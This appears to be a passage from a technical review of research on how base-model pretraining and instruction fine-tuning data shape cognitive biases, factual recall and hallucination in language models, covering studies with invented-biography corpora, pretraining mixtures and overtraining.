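For belief bias, it hardly matters which dataset a model was tuned on. Using Flan instead of Tulu-2 changes OLMo's score by −0.03 and T5's by +0.02, an interaction of −0.05. But the two untuned bases score about the same, and tuning on either dataset moves them in opposite directions. If "no fine-tuning" counts as one of the datasets, the interaction is 0.35 to 0.40 in size. The direction of the change seems to depend on the base, although no one could have predicted it from the untuned scores. Those scores may be near zero simply because the untuned models couldn't handle the questions, as both scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU.

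On MMLU, the choice of instruction data matters slightly more for T5 than for OLMo. Flan raises T5's score about 4 points more than Tulu-2 does, and OLMo's about 1 point more. This difference may have little to do with what the base models learned in pretraining, because T5's training setup allowed only 128 tokens per answer and may have cut off much of Tulu-2's longer replies.

### How much the random seed matters

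Bias scores varied considerably between runs that differed only in the seed. The standard deviation across three seeds, averaged over the 32 biases, was between 0.08 and 0.13 for the four combinations. Itzhak and colleagues treat any score within 0.088 of zero as neutral, so a change of seed could easily turn a neutral result into a biased one. For example, the three runs of T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group.

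Overall MMLU accuracy was much steadier, partly because it averages over a very large number of questions. Its standard deviation was about 1 point or less in every combination. When the researchers split MMLU into 17 subject groups, the scores varied only slightly less than the bias scores. Factual knowledge may well be stable across seeds, but the hallucination rate of long answers could still vary, since it also depends on how much a model writes and when it refuses.

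### Do the models group by base or by data?

Itzhak and colleagues compared whole patterns of bias by representing each model as a list of its 32 scores and measuring the distances between the lists. They then grouped the models by base model, and separately by instruction data, and checked which grouping was tighter.

The silhouette score measures this. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. The model's silhouette is

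s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for the grouping is the average over all models. A score of 1 means tight groups that are far apart, zero means that the groups overlap completely, and a negative score means that models tend to be closer to the wrong group.

| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
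| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The last column uses a more detailed list, with a separate score for each of 200 scenarios for 30 of the biases.

The researchers checked these results with a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels among the models 100 times and recomputed the score each time. A grouping passed if the real labels scored better than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, which means it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Grouping by base model passed with both lists, while grouping by instruction data passed only with the longer one. The instruction data therefore had a detectable effect too.

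The test compares each grouping with chance, not with the other grouping, and with only two base models it can't show that the result holds for base models in general. The separation is also weak, since models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average and models with different bases were 1.33 apart, a difference of 12%.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the interaction between base model and instruction data, which silhouette scores don't measure directly. For each bias, the four combinations give an average difference between the bases, an average difference between the datasets, and an interaction. Squaring these, summing them over the 32 biases and subtracting the amount expected from seed variation alone attributes about 55% of the remainder to the base, 27% to the data and 19% to the interaction. These shares are imprecise because a few biases supply most of the total.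 The halo effect, in which one good trait colours the whole judgement, has one of the clearer interactions. Using Flan instead of Tulu-2 lowered it by 0.19 in OLMo and raised it by 0.11 in T5. The base therefore mattered most, as Itzhak and colleagues conclude, but for some biases the better dataset depended on the base.

### Does the result carry over to hallucination?

OLMo and T5 differ in more than their pretraining text. T5 is larger and uses one part of its network to process the prompt and another to generate the answer. It was also trained to fill in missing stretches of text, whereas OLMo was trained to predict the next token. Any of these differences could make T5 models resemble each other.

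A second comparison avoids some of these problems. Itzhak and colleagues tested six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of user conversations with ChatGPT. The two base models are similar in size and general design. The silhouette was 0.096 for grouping by base and 0.014 for grouping by data, much as before. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random split has a 10% chance of matching the split by base, which is too high for a permutation test to reach the usual 5% threshold. One group of developers also made all three Mistral models and none of the Llama models, so its training habits could explain the result as well as the base could.

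Another concern is that the main experiment used LoRA, which may preserve more of the base model's behaviour than full fine-tuning would. The LoRA models achieved at least 85% of the original tuned models' gains on MMLU, but their scores across the 32 biases correlated only moderately with the originals' scores (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). For belief bias on valid arguments, the original tuned T5 scored 0.50 and the LoRA version scored 0.10.

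The main reason these results on bias may not apply to hallucination is that a biased decision and a false claim are different kinds of error. Hallucination depends partly on the facts a model has learned, which ordinary instruction data changes little, and partly on whether the model answers when it lacks the relevant facts, which a few hundred example refusals can change a great deal. The model's factual knowledge may persist through tuning as the biases did, but there is much less reason to expect its tendency to answer without that knowledge to persist.

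Even for biases, the base model doesn't always matter more than the fine-tuning data. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues reduced social bias in pretrained models before fine-tuning them on two classification tasks. This did little to reduce discrimination by the finished classifiers, which biases in the fine-tuning data explained better than biases in the pretrained models. The base model probably has less influence here than it does with open-ended instruction data, because a classifier's training data specifies the exact decision the model has to make.

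### Hallucinated nationalities

An older experiment measures hallucination, but in models tuned only to summarize. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues replaced the names in short Wikipedia biographies with names from other countries. One altered text describes Naoki Tsukahara as a former athlete from France. A summarizer built on the base model BART wrote that he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father. The researchers counted a summary as a hallucination if it gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text.

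One experiment compared two base models, BART and PEGASUS, after both were tuned on the same dataset of news summaries, XSum. It also varied how much of BART was tuned, including by using adapters. These are small added modules that, like LoRA, leave the original weights fixed. The table shows the percentage of summaries with a hallucinated nationality, by the origin of the inserted name.

| Model, tuned on XSum | American | European | Asian | African |
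|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all weights | 2.8 | 13.1 | 27.1 | 3.7 |
| PEGASUS, all weights | 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| BART, adapters only | 2.1 | 8.1 | 12.8 | 1.4 |
| BART, last layer only | 0.7 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 1.0 |

Fine-tuning on the same data produced about six times as many hallucinations for Asian names in BART as in PEGASUS. Knowledge stored in the base model seems to be part of the reason. Before tuning, the researchers had both models complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" with a country. BART was right for 71% of the Asian names and PEGASUS for 44%. Within each model, the nationalities it guessed more accurately also tended to be the ones it later hallucinated more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. However, PEGASUS also copied much longer stretches of the source text, which left it fewer chances to hallucinate.

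When Ladhak and colleagues tuned BART on two other sets of news summaries, it hallucinated less, but the correlation with its earlier associations rose above 0.9. They conclude that tuning changes how many hallucinations appear but not how they are distributed. This broadly holds across datasets but less well across tuning methods, since the rate for Asian names was twice the European rate with full tuning but almost four times the European rate when only the last layer was tuned. They did not tune PEGASUS on the other two datasets, so it is unknown how the effects of base model and dataset interact.

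### Qwen and Olmo on the same instructions

For instruction-tuned models, Becker and colleagues came closest to exchanging base models and instruction data. They tuned Qwen 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B on the original OASST1 answers and on answers rewritten to leave out claims outside the base model's knowledge. The table compares the models' biography results under different ways of scoring refusals.

| Scoring | Qwen: unchanged | Qwen: rewritten | Change | Olmo: unchanged | Olmo: rewritten | Change |
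|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported-claim share | 36.0 | 56.2 | +20.2 | 37.3 | 47.3 | +10.0 |
| Refusals count as 100% | 34.1 | 76.4 | +42.3 | 35.2 | 56.6 | +21.4 |
| Refusals count as zero | 33.3 | 26.0 | −7.3 | 34.6 | 32.6 | −2.0 |

After fine-tuning on the unchanged answers, Olmo and Qwen made unsupported claims at almost the same rate. Each made about 9,000, and their shares differ by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance because each model was run only once. The similarity is a little surprising, because Olmo is nearly twice as large and did better when the researchers probed the base models about the claims in OASST1, giving a supporting reply 71% of the time, compared with 62% for Qwen.

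The sign of the interaction between base model and instruction data depends on how refusals are scored. Rewriting the data raised the share of claims that were supported by 10.2 points more for Qwen than for Olmo, but if refusals count as zero, rewriting lowered both models' scores, and Qwen's fell more. Qwen made 78% fewer unsupported claims after rewriting and Olmo 54% fewer, but Qwen also lost 49% of its supported claims and Olmo 30%. The clearest difference is how cautious the two models became, with Qwen declining about twice as many biographies as Olmo.

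Pretraining might explain that difference. When Olmo failed to support a claim during probing, it contradicted the claim about as often as it gave an unrelated reply, while Qwen gave unrelated replies twice as often as it contradicted the claim. A base model that tends to commit to a wrong answer may be harder to teach to refuse. This is speculative, though, and the models' other differences could explain the result at least as well.

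More fundamentally, the experiment isn't factorial. Write d for the unchanged answers and r(b) for the answers rewritten for base b. Becker and colleagues compare

[H(Qwen, r(Qwen)) − H(Qwen, d)] with [H(Olmo, r(Olmo)) − H(Olmo, d)].

The rewritten sets contain a similar share of known claims, but the claims themselves may differ. Without tuning Qwen on r(Olmo) and Olmo on r(Qwen), we cannot tell whether the base models responded differently or whether training on one set produced more caution.

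### Other partial exchanges

*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) exchanged data between two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA and Qwen. Each model generated preference data for reducing hallucination, and each was then tuned on both sets. A model generally improved most with its own data, but the other model's data still helped. This is what one would expect if data works best when it fits the base model. The evidence is weak, however, because the training was preference optimization rather than instruction fine-tuning, and the models started with different vision systems as well as different language models.

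*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tests several base models but only one kind of tuning data. The models are Qwen in three sizes and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, all tuned on long reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. On three benchmarks, they hallucinated more than the corresponding official instruction-tuned versions. Without a comparison to the untuned base models, the effect of the reasoning data can't be separated from that of each developer's own tuning recipe.

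Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest full grid of base models and datasets in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They tuned 12 base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets, and report results mainly for ten of the models. Across 12 benchmarks, the datasets had broadly similar effects on every base model, and five underlying patterns accounted for more than 90% of the variation. But some base models gained from almost every dataset while others gained little, and two datasets with similar effects on one model could have opposite effects on another.

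They also found that datasets tended to help more when they had low perplexity for the base model, meaning that the model could already predict the text fairly well. A dataset's perplexity can differ between base models, which may explain such interactions. This explanation resembles the mismatch hypothesis, but perplexity also reflects style and format, so it is not a measure of unknown facts.

As on the Hallucinations Leaderboard, the models resembled others built on the same base. When Harada and colleagues mapped 757 tuned models by the probabilities they gave to test questions, the models separated almost perfectly by base and only weakly by training data. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave nearly the same map, which makes LoRA a less serious objection to the cross-tuning result. Their benchmarks don't settle the question for hallucination, because they scored TruthfulQA by word overlap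 and their Natural Questions scores don't distinguish wrong answers from refusals. The Flan data also included training questions from Natural Questions, so the gain on that test may partly come from training on similar questions.

### What a decisive experiment would need

Harada and colleagues said they would release all their models. Running a biography test on the ten-by-ten grid would take little compute and would show how strongly the base model and instruction data interact in their effect on hallucination. The test could not show which feature of pretraining causes the interactions. Identifying that feature would require base models that differ in only one choice, such as whether the corpus included much medical text. Each version should also be pretrained at least twice, so that a chance result of one run isn't mistaken for an effect of the corpus.

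Call the two kinds of base A and B. Researchers would make one instruction set that keeps only the claims A knows and another that keeps only those B knows, with the same prompts, answer lengths and number of refusals. They would tune every base on both sets and on the unchanged answers, and also test it untuned. The mismatch hypothesis predicts that

[H(A, r(B)) − H(A, r(A))] + [H(B, r(A)) − H(B, r(B))]

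is greater than zero, meaning that each base hallucinates less with data fitted to its own knowledge. If one set is better for every base by the same amount, that advantage cancels out. If the expression is close to zero but the tuned bases still differ, pretraining affects the level of hallucination and fitting the data to the base adds nothing.

This works only if the base models have learned sufficiently different facts. Two models that had learned the same 80% of the claims would get nearly identical instruction data. The tests should cover long factual answers and faithfulness to a supplied text, and include some questions that a model ought to refuse and similar ones that it ought to answer.

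Small interactions would still be hard to detect. With rates like those in the invented case B and a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, 3,000 test questions and five seeds per combination would give the estimated interaction a standard error of about 2.5 points. An interaction of 5 points would be only two standard errors from zero. Giving every model the same questions should reduce this standard error somewhat, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others.

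Four bases, three instruction sets and five seeds make 60 fine-tuning runs. This is feasible, since a run on 1,000 examples took Harada and colleagues about half an hour on average. Pretraining the bases is more expensive, and Itzhak and colleagues decided against it for that reason. It becomes practical with much smaller models and a corpus that the researchers write themselves, which also lets them know exactly which facts each base has seen.

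## Pretraining on invented facts, then fine-tuning

When a model trained on web text names Lincoln's birthplace correctly, it may have learned the fact from a biography, or it may have read the same question and answer on a quiz page. The second explanation is very hard to rule out by searching trillions of tokens. Researchers avoid this problem by pretraining on facts about invented people. Because they write every sentence about these people, they know exactly which facts the model has read, how often and in what words. They can also pretrain two models on texts that differ only in wording, fine-tune both on the same questions, and attribute any large difference in the answers to the wording.

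### One biography or five

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) uses 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program wrote one sentence for each fact, using one of about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park.

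They trained a small model (124 million parameters) from random weights only on these biographies, until it predicted the facts in them with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on six questions about each person in one half of the group and tested it on the same six questions about the other half. The model had been trained on biographies of everyone in the test, but not on questions about them. Instruction fine-tuning requires similar generalization, since its examples cover only a tiny part of what users later ask.

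| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One per person, facts in random order | 4.4% |
| Five per person, reworded, facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five per person, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

The 9.7% figure overstates how well the first model did on most of the facts. It got 33% of the birth dates right, because the date always came straight after the name, but averaged only about 5% on the other five facts. Answering "New York" every time would score 13.7% on the city of work.

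Fine-tuning could not fix this. Allen-Zhu and Li tried full fine-tuning and many LoRA settings, and also tried a larger model (682 million parameters) trained on each biography 1,350 times. With full fine-tuning, the model learned almost all the answers in the fine-tuning data but still could not answer the same questions about other people.

These models always give an answer, so every failure is a false statement. H(b,q), where q is the fine-tuning questions, is about 90% for the base trained on one biography per person in a fixed order, and about 3% for the base trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person. Neither base was trained on questions before fine-tuning, so without it both would presumably have failed almost every question. If so, the same fine-tuning data cut the error rate by about 10 percentage points in the first model and 97 in the second. The bases differed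 only in the wording and order of their pretraining text.

This complicates the mismatch hypothesis. A search of the pretraining corpus, like the one by Xue and colleagues, would find every fact in this test, yet the first base model performed much as if most of them were absent.

The timing of the questions matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li trained another model on the biographies and questions together from the start, again with questions about only half the people. It answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even with one biography per person, and rewording the biographies made little further difference. But questions and answers made up 80% of that model's training text, and smaller shares tended to work less well. The share is much smaller for real base models. Olmo 3's whole mid-training stage, which includes instruction data among much else, makes up only about 3%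 of its training text.

### Where the model stores a fact

To find out what rewording changes inside the model, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on its internal activity while keeping nearly all of its weights fixed. They gave the model a biography and had a probe predict the person's employer at several points in the text. In the model trained on one biography per person in a fixed order, the probe was right about 2% of the time, hardly better than guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. In the model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probe was right nearly every time before any facts had appeared.

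The first model had apparently learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT, so works for Meta", and the second had learned "Anya Briar Forger works for Meta". Either association works well for predicting the next word of a biography whose facts come in a fixed order. But a question usually contains only the name, and the first model has no direct link from the name to the employer.

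Another probe received only the name. Its accuracy on each pretrained model correlated closely with how well that model answered questions after fine-tuning, so the researchers could have predicted the outcome from the base model alone. Because they controlled the wording, it is safe to call the wording a cause. The probes show only that storage under the name correlates with successful fine-tuning, which is weaker evidence that one leads to the other.

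Varied wording doesn't always lead a model to link a fact directly to the person's name. In another dataset, the sentences varied and the order of the other facts changed, but the birth city always came somewhere after the birth date. A probe predicted the city much more accurately once the date had appeared, which suggests that the model had partly linked the city to the date.

### Reworded celebrities help everyone else

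A developer can't collect five biographies of every obscure person. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and reordered biographies, and left the original people with one biography each, in random order. They fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

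Text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, and the gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format. Training on the celebrities' biographies seems to teach the model how to read that kind of text, so that it attaches facts to a person's name even when it sees only one version of the biography. This makes the 9.7% result less worrying for real models. Their web training data includes many versions of famous people's lives alongside text about obscure people, so they may still be able to recall a fact that appears on only one page.

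Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, isolated a similar kind of transfer. They trained two copies of an existing model, Pythia-410M, on the capitals of invented countries. They trained one copy on the first 1,000 capitals written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B," and the other on the same capitals written in five forms, including questions and instructions. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. The table shows how often each copy correctly named the new capitals. The last three prompts in the table were not in the training data.

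| Prompt | Statements only | Five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had learned the new capitals equally well, but only the second could produce them after a colon. The second copy didn't need true facts to learn to do this. Accuracy on the two colon prompts still averaged 68% when the first stage used false capitals, and 94% when it used currencies. At a 5% dose, other forms of request raised accuracy on the third prompt to 38.1%, while reworded statements raised it to only 0.3%.

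The transfer is narrower than the near-perfect scores suggest. One of the five training forms was "Capital of A: B", which differs from the third prompt only by a dash. The prompt "X's capital is" was much less similar to the training forms and improved far less.

The model still stored the facts it failed to produce. When Jang and colleagues replaced the internal state just before the answer with the state from a prompt that worked, accuracy on the third prompt rose from zero to 96.3%. A model can therefore fail to produce a fact it has stored for at least two reasons. It may have attached the fact to the wrong part of the text, as in the single biographies, or it may have attached it correctly but not learned to respond to that kind of prompt. Ordinary instruction data seems much more likely to fix the second problem than the first.

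### How false confidence develops in pretraining

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to track a model's learning during pretraining. Their standard model had 44 million parameters and learned about 64,000 people. A program wrote a new biography each time a person appeared in the training data, with varied sentences in random order, which gave the model the variety that Allen-Zhu and Li found necessary. Zucchet's team tested whether the model could fill in a person's facts in sentences it had not seen about that person.

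They compared the model's loss with that of an ideal model that knows how common each answer is but nothing about individuals. If 100 fields of study are equally common, this ideal model gives each a probability of 1%, and its loss is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. A lower loss means the model knows something about particular people, while a higher loss means it is confidently wrong.

The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each answer was, which took very little time. Its loss then stayed flat at the level expected of a model that knows no individual facts, and this plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. The model began to learn individual facts only in the third phase. During the plateau, it developed the attention patterns that connect a fact to the right name. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the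 plateau disappeared.

Uneven frequency shortened the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues made the i-th most common person appear in proportion to

i^(−α).

At α = 0 everyone appears equally often, and at α = 0.7 the most common person appears about 25 times as often as the hundredth most common. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size, but the model then learned about the rarest people more slowly.

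Changing the mix during training avoided much of this trade-off. The researchers started with a subset of the people and later switched to everyone. With 128,000 people in total, the model reached 94.9% accuracy. To check that the gain didn't come simply from having fewer people to learn, they trained another model on only 83,000 people. It reached 97.7% on those, which amounts to 63.3% across all 128,000. Two base models trained on the same people could therefore learn different numbers of facts because of the order of the training data. Different fine-tuning examples would then be unfamiliar to each model.

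Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Soon after the plateau, as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, its loss on the unseen people rose above the no-knowledge level because it had started to give confident false answers. For example, a model that put 90% of its probability on one random field of study and spread the rest evenly would have an average loss of about 6.8 instead of 4.6.

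The model showed false confidence before any fine-tuning, so instruction data can't be the only source of it. The model was still less confident about people who were not in its pretraining data than about people who were. Fine-tuning could in principle use that difference, although this experiment did not test that.

### Adding new people by fine-tuning

Next, Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, and more new people made the collapse worse. The model retained some of the old facts, since its accuracy stayed above zero even where the loss had returned almost to the no-knowledge level.

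Replay, which means mixing old biographies into the new data, reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. The model then recovered some of what it had lost.

The rapid collapse caused by fine-tuning on new people didn't occur when the fine-tuning data covered people who were already in the pretraining data. The researchers pretrained a model on facts about 128,000 people, with 8,000 of them appearing eight times as often as the others. After pretraining, the model recalled about half the facts about the less common people. Fine-tuning on their biographies raised this to nearly 70%.

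Gekhman and colleagues found a similar contrast between known and unknown facts in PaLM 2, but the damage built up slowly, over many passes through the data. Zucchet and colleagues' model has only 44 million parameters and much less room for new facts, so large models probably wouldn't collapse as quickly. The small model's attention patterns barely changed during the collapse, and Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the new facts overwrote associations in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

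Varied wording also seems to reduce this damage. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) used LoRA to teach Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts, one after another, and then tested it on the first 19. The model answered 2.9% of the questions correctly when it had learned each fact from a repeated statement, and 36.8% when it had learned from varied examples. The variation was in the fine-tuning data, so developers may be able to limit the damage without changing the base model.

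### What these experiments leave out

The largest model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies is tiny by current standards, and the text is far more regular than a real corpus. Every biography gives the same six kinds of fact, and in the worst case 100,000 biographies present them in the same order. Pages generated from a database are probably the nearest equivalent on the web. The main experiments also included no questions until fine-tuning, while real pretraining data contains many.

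A more serious gap for studying hallucination is that the models had no way to abstain. Allen-Zhu and Li counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the stored one, so a model was marked wrong whenever it couldn't retrieve a fact. If half of the first model's fine-tuning examples had taught it to say "I don't know", many of its errors might have become refusals. The experiments give strong evidence that pretraining affects whether the right answer is available after fine-tuning, but they can't show how often a chat model would invent an answer when the right one is unavailable. They also don't test faithfulness to a document, because the questions come without one.

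### Rewording real documents

Later studies have tried rewording on natural text, with much smaller gains. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) tested it on an early version of a trillion-parameter model, using wiki text and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over one reworded version, and 28.9% after a single pass over ten reworded versions. The gain is 5 points, compared with 87 for the invented biographies. A smaller gain is to be expected, because the model's training data probably already contained many of the facts in several wordings.

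Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, avoided that overlap. They chose 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that appeared after OLMo-2's training data ended, and continued pretraining on them. Some models read the original documents repeatedly, and others read paraphrases too. A third kind of text, which they call auxiliary views, explains the same material as a blog post, a textbook chapter, and questions and answers. Every model saw the same number of tokens about the documents. These are the multiple-choice scores of the 7-billion-parameter model in the setup closest to its original pretraining:

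| Further training on | Stated facts | Inferences from the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference here, while explaining the material in new ways clearly helped. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases helped when batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update to its weights, was small, and that the benefit shrank as batches grew. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of only 96 sequences, so their result may overstate how much paraphrasing would help in a large pretraining run.

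The two experiments measure somewhat different things, however. Lee and colleagues tested base models with a few worked examples and did not then fine-tune them on questions. A model can also recognize the right option in a multiple-choice test without being able to produce it. Their results are therefore better evidence of how well a model learns a document than of whether fine-tuning enables it to recall what it learned.

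Released models seem to store facts they can't readily produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also correctly answered four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse (giving the concert venue and asking for the band, for example). The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly 26% to 34% directly.

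Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. It could directly recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited. This gap in recall is consistent with facts being harder to recall when the corpus contains few versions of them, but page visits only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in training. Post-training could also explain part of the gap, since these are finished chat models.

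These models did about equally well whether a question kept close to Wikipedia's wording or used more natural wording, unlike the small models that Jang and colleagues trained. When Calderon and colleagues let reasoning models think before answering, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed when answering directly.

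## Changing the text and length of real pretraining runs

Experiments with corpora about invented people show that the wording of pretraining text can decide whether fine-tuning works, but those corpora are very different from web text. Other researchers have changed ordinary pretraining runs by mixing sources in different proportions, training for longer, or replacing web text with synthetic text. Such changes can affect hallucination by changing how many facts a model can produce or what it does when it can't produce one.

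Let K be the share of questions a model can answer correctly, and R the share of the remaining questions that it declines. The share of all questions that get a false answer is then

F = (1 − K)(1 − R).

Suppose longer pretraining raises the share of questions a model answers correctly (K) from 30% to 40%, but lowers the share of the remaining questions it declines to answer (R) from 50% to 30%. False answers then rise from 35% to 42% of all questions, even though the model knows more. A study that reports only accuracy measures K but not R.

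### Nine corpora, one instruction dataset

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of text, then fine-tuned all of them on Tulu-2. The web text in each mixture came from one of three collections: RefinedWeb (lightly filtered), FineWeb-Edu (only educational pages) or DCLM (scored for quality by a model). Web text made up 65%, 45% or 25% of each mixture, and the rest was code and curated sources such as Wikipedia.

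The researchers gave every model 20 multiple-choice tests before and after tuning. For each test and model size, they computed the correlation

r = corr(a_before, a_after),

where a_before lists the accuracies of the nine base models and a_after those of the nine tuned ones. If r is 1, the differences between mixtures survive tuning in exact proportion. If r is zero, the base models' scores don't help predict which tuned model will do best. They did the same for confidence, meaning the average probability a model gives to the option it picks. The table shows the average correlations.

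| Type of test | Accuracy, 240M | Accuracy, 1B | Confidence, 240M | Confidence, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (7 tests) | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Science (4) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (4) | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Meaning of words and sentences (5) | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| All 20 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The choice of corpus therefore still affects accuracy after identical fine-tuning, though a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about 35% of the variation between mixtures. The rise from 0.49 to 0.59 could easily be chance, because with nine mixtures the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.59 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 20 tests reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because all the tests use the same nine models.

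Tuning can also shrink the difference between models even when scores before and after tuning are highly correlated. Before tuning, the 1-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 2.5 points higher on science than those trained on RefinedWeb. Tuning on the same instruction data cut that lead by about two thirds, to 0.8 points. The web text may not explain all of the original lead, since the RefinedWeb mixtures also used a different collection of code.

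Results from the small models were sometimes the opposite of those from the larger ones. Before tuning, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on the sentence-implication tests by 5.0 points in the 240-million-parameter models and lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger ones. Small-scale studies of pretraining, including the experiments on invented facts, may therefore not predict what happens in larger models.

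### What happens to confidence

In the small models, a corpus that made the base model confident usually made the tuned model confident too. The link was much weaker in the larger models, especially on the common-sense and science tests. Fan and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reorganizes confidence more in larger models. The trend is tentative because they compared only two sizes, but it fits the sharp rise in confident errors that Huang, Li and colleagues found after tuning larger models.

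A developer therefore can't assume that a well-calibrated base model will stay well calibrated after tuning. Calibration depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy, and tuning can change either one, so calibration might not carry over even if confidence carried over perfectly.

Fan and colleagues use their own measure of calibration, the correlation between accuracy and confidence across tests of the same type. In the larger models, it was 0.81 before tuning and 0.83 after for science, but −0.12 before and −0.16 after for common sense. They interpret the negative values as a sign that the models are more confident when they are wrong, but the measure doesn't show this because it compares whole tests, not individual answers. A model could also get a perfect score of 1 while being overconfident by 30 percentage points on every test, for example if it was right 40%, 50% and 60% of the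 time on three tests with confidence of 70%, 80% and 90%. The science result therefore shows only that the models were more confident on the easier tests.

All 20 tests are multiple choice, so the models could not invent a name or decline to answer. The study gives evidence about K, or at least about recognizing a correct answer, but not about R or how many false claims the models would make in their own words.

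### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning do more damage

A longer pretraining run usually produces a better base model, but it may not produce a better tuned one. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, each on the same conversations. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and 2% lower on a school science test than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

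The base model that scored higher before fine-tuning scored lower after it, so the effect of fine-tuning depended on the base model. The proposed explanation is that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive, so a change of the same size destroys more of what the model has learned.

The OLMo checkpoints can't establish this because OLMo's developers lowered the learning rate during training, so later checkpoints also differ in learning rate. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own small models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise worsened predictions of web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. At first, the base model improved faster than this damage grew, so the noisy model improved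 too. Beyond some point, the damage grew faster, and extra pretraining made the noisy model worse. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

They also derive the turning point for a simplified linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Let σ_n be the strength of the nth feature, d the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Learning that feature changes the loss after noise by at least

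(2dγ² − σ_n)σ_n.

The feature improves the network's predictions by σ_n², but noise can also damage the feature, which worsens them by 2dγ²σ_n. Once all the features left to learn are weaker than 2dγ², more pretraining does net harm. Making smaller changes to the weights, in practice by lowering the learning rate, postpones that point but may leave the model unable to learn the new task well.

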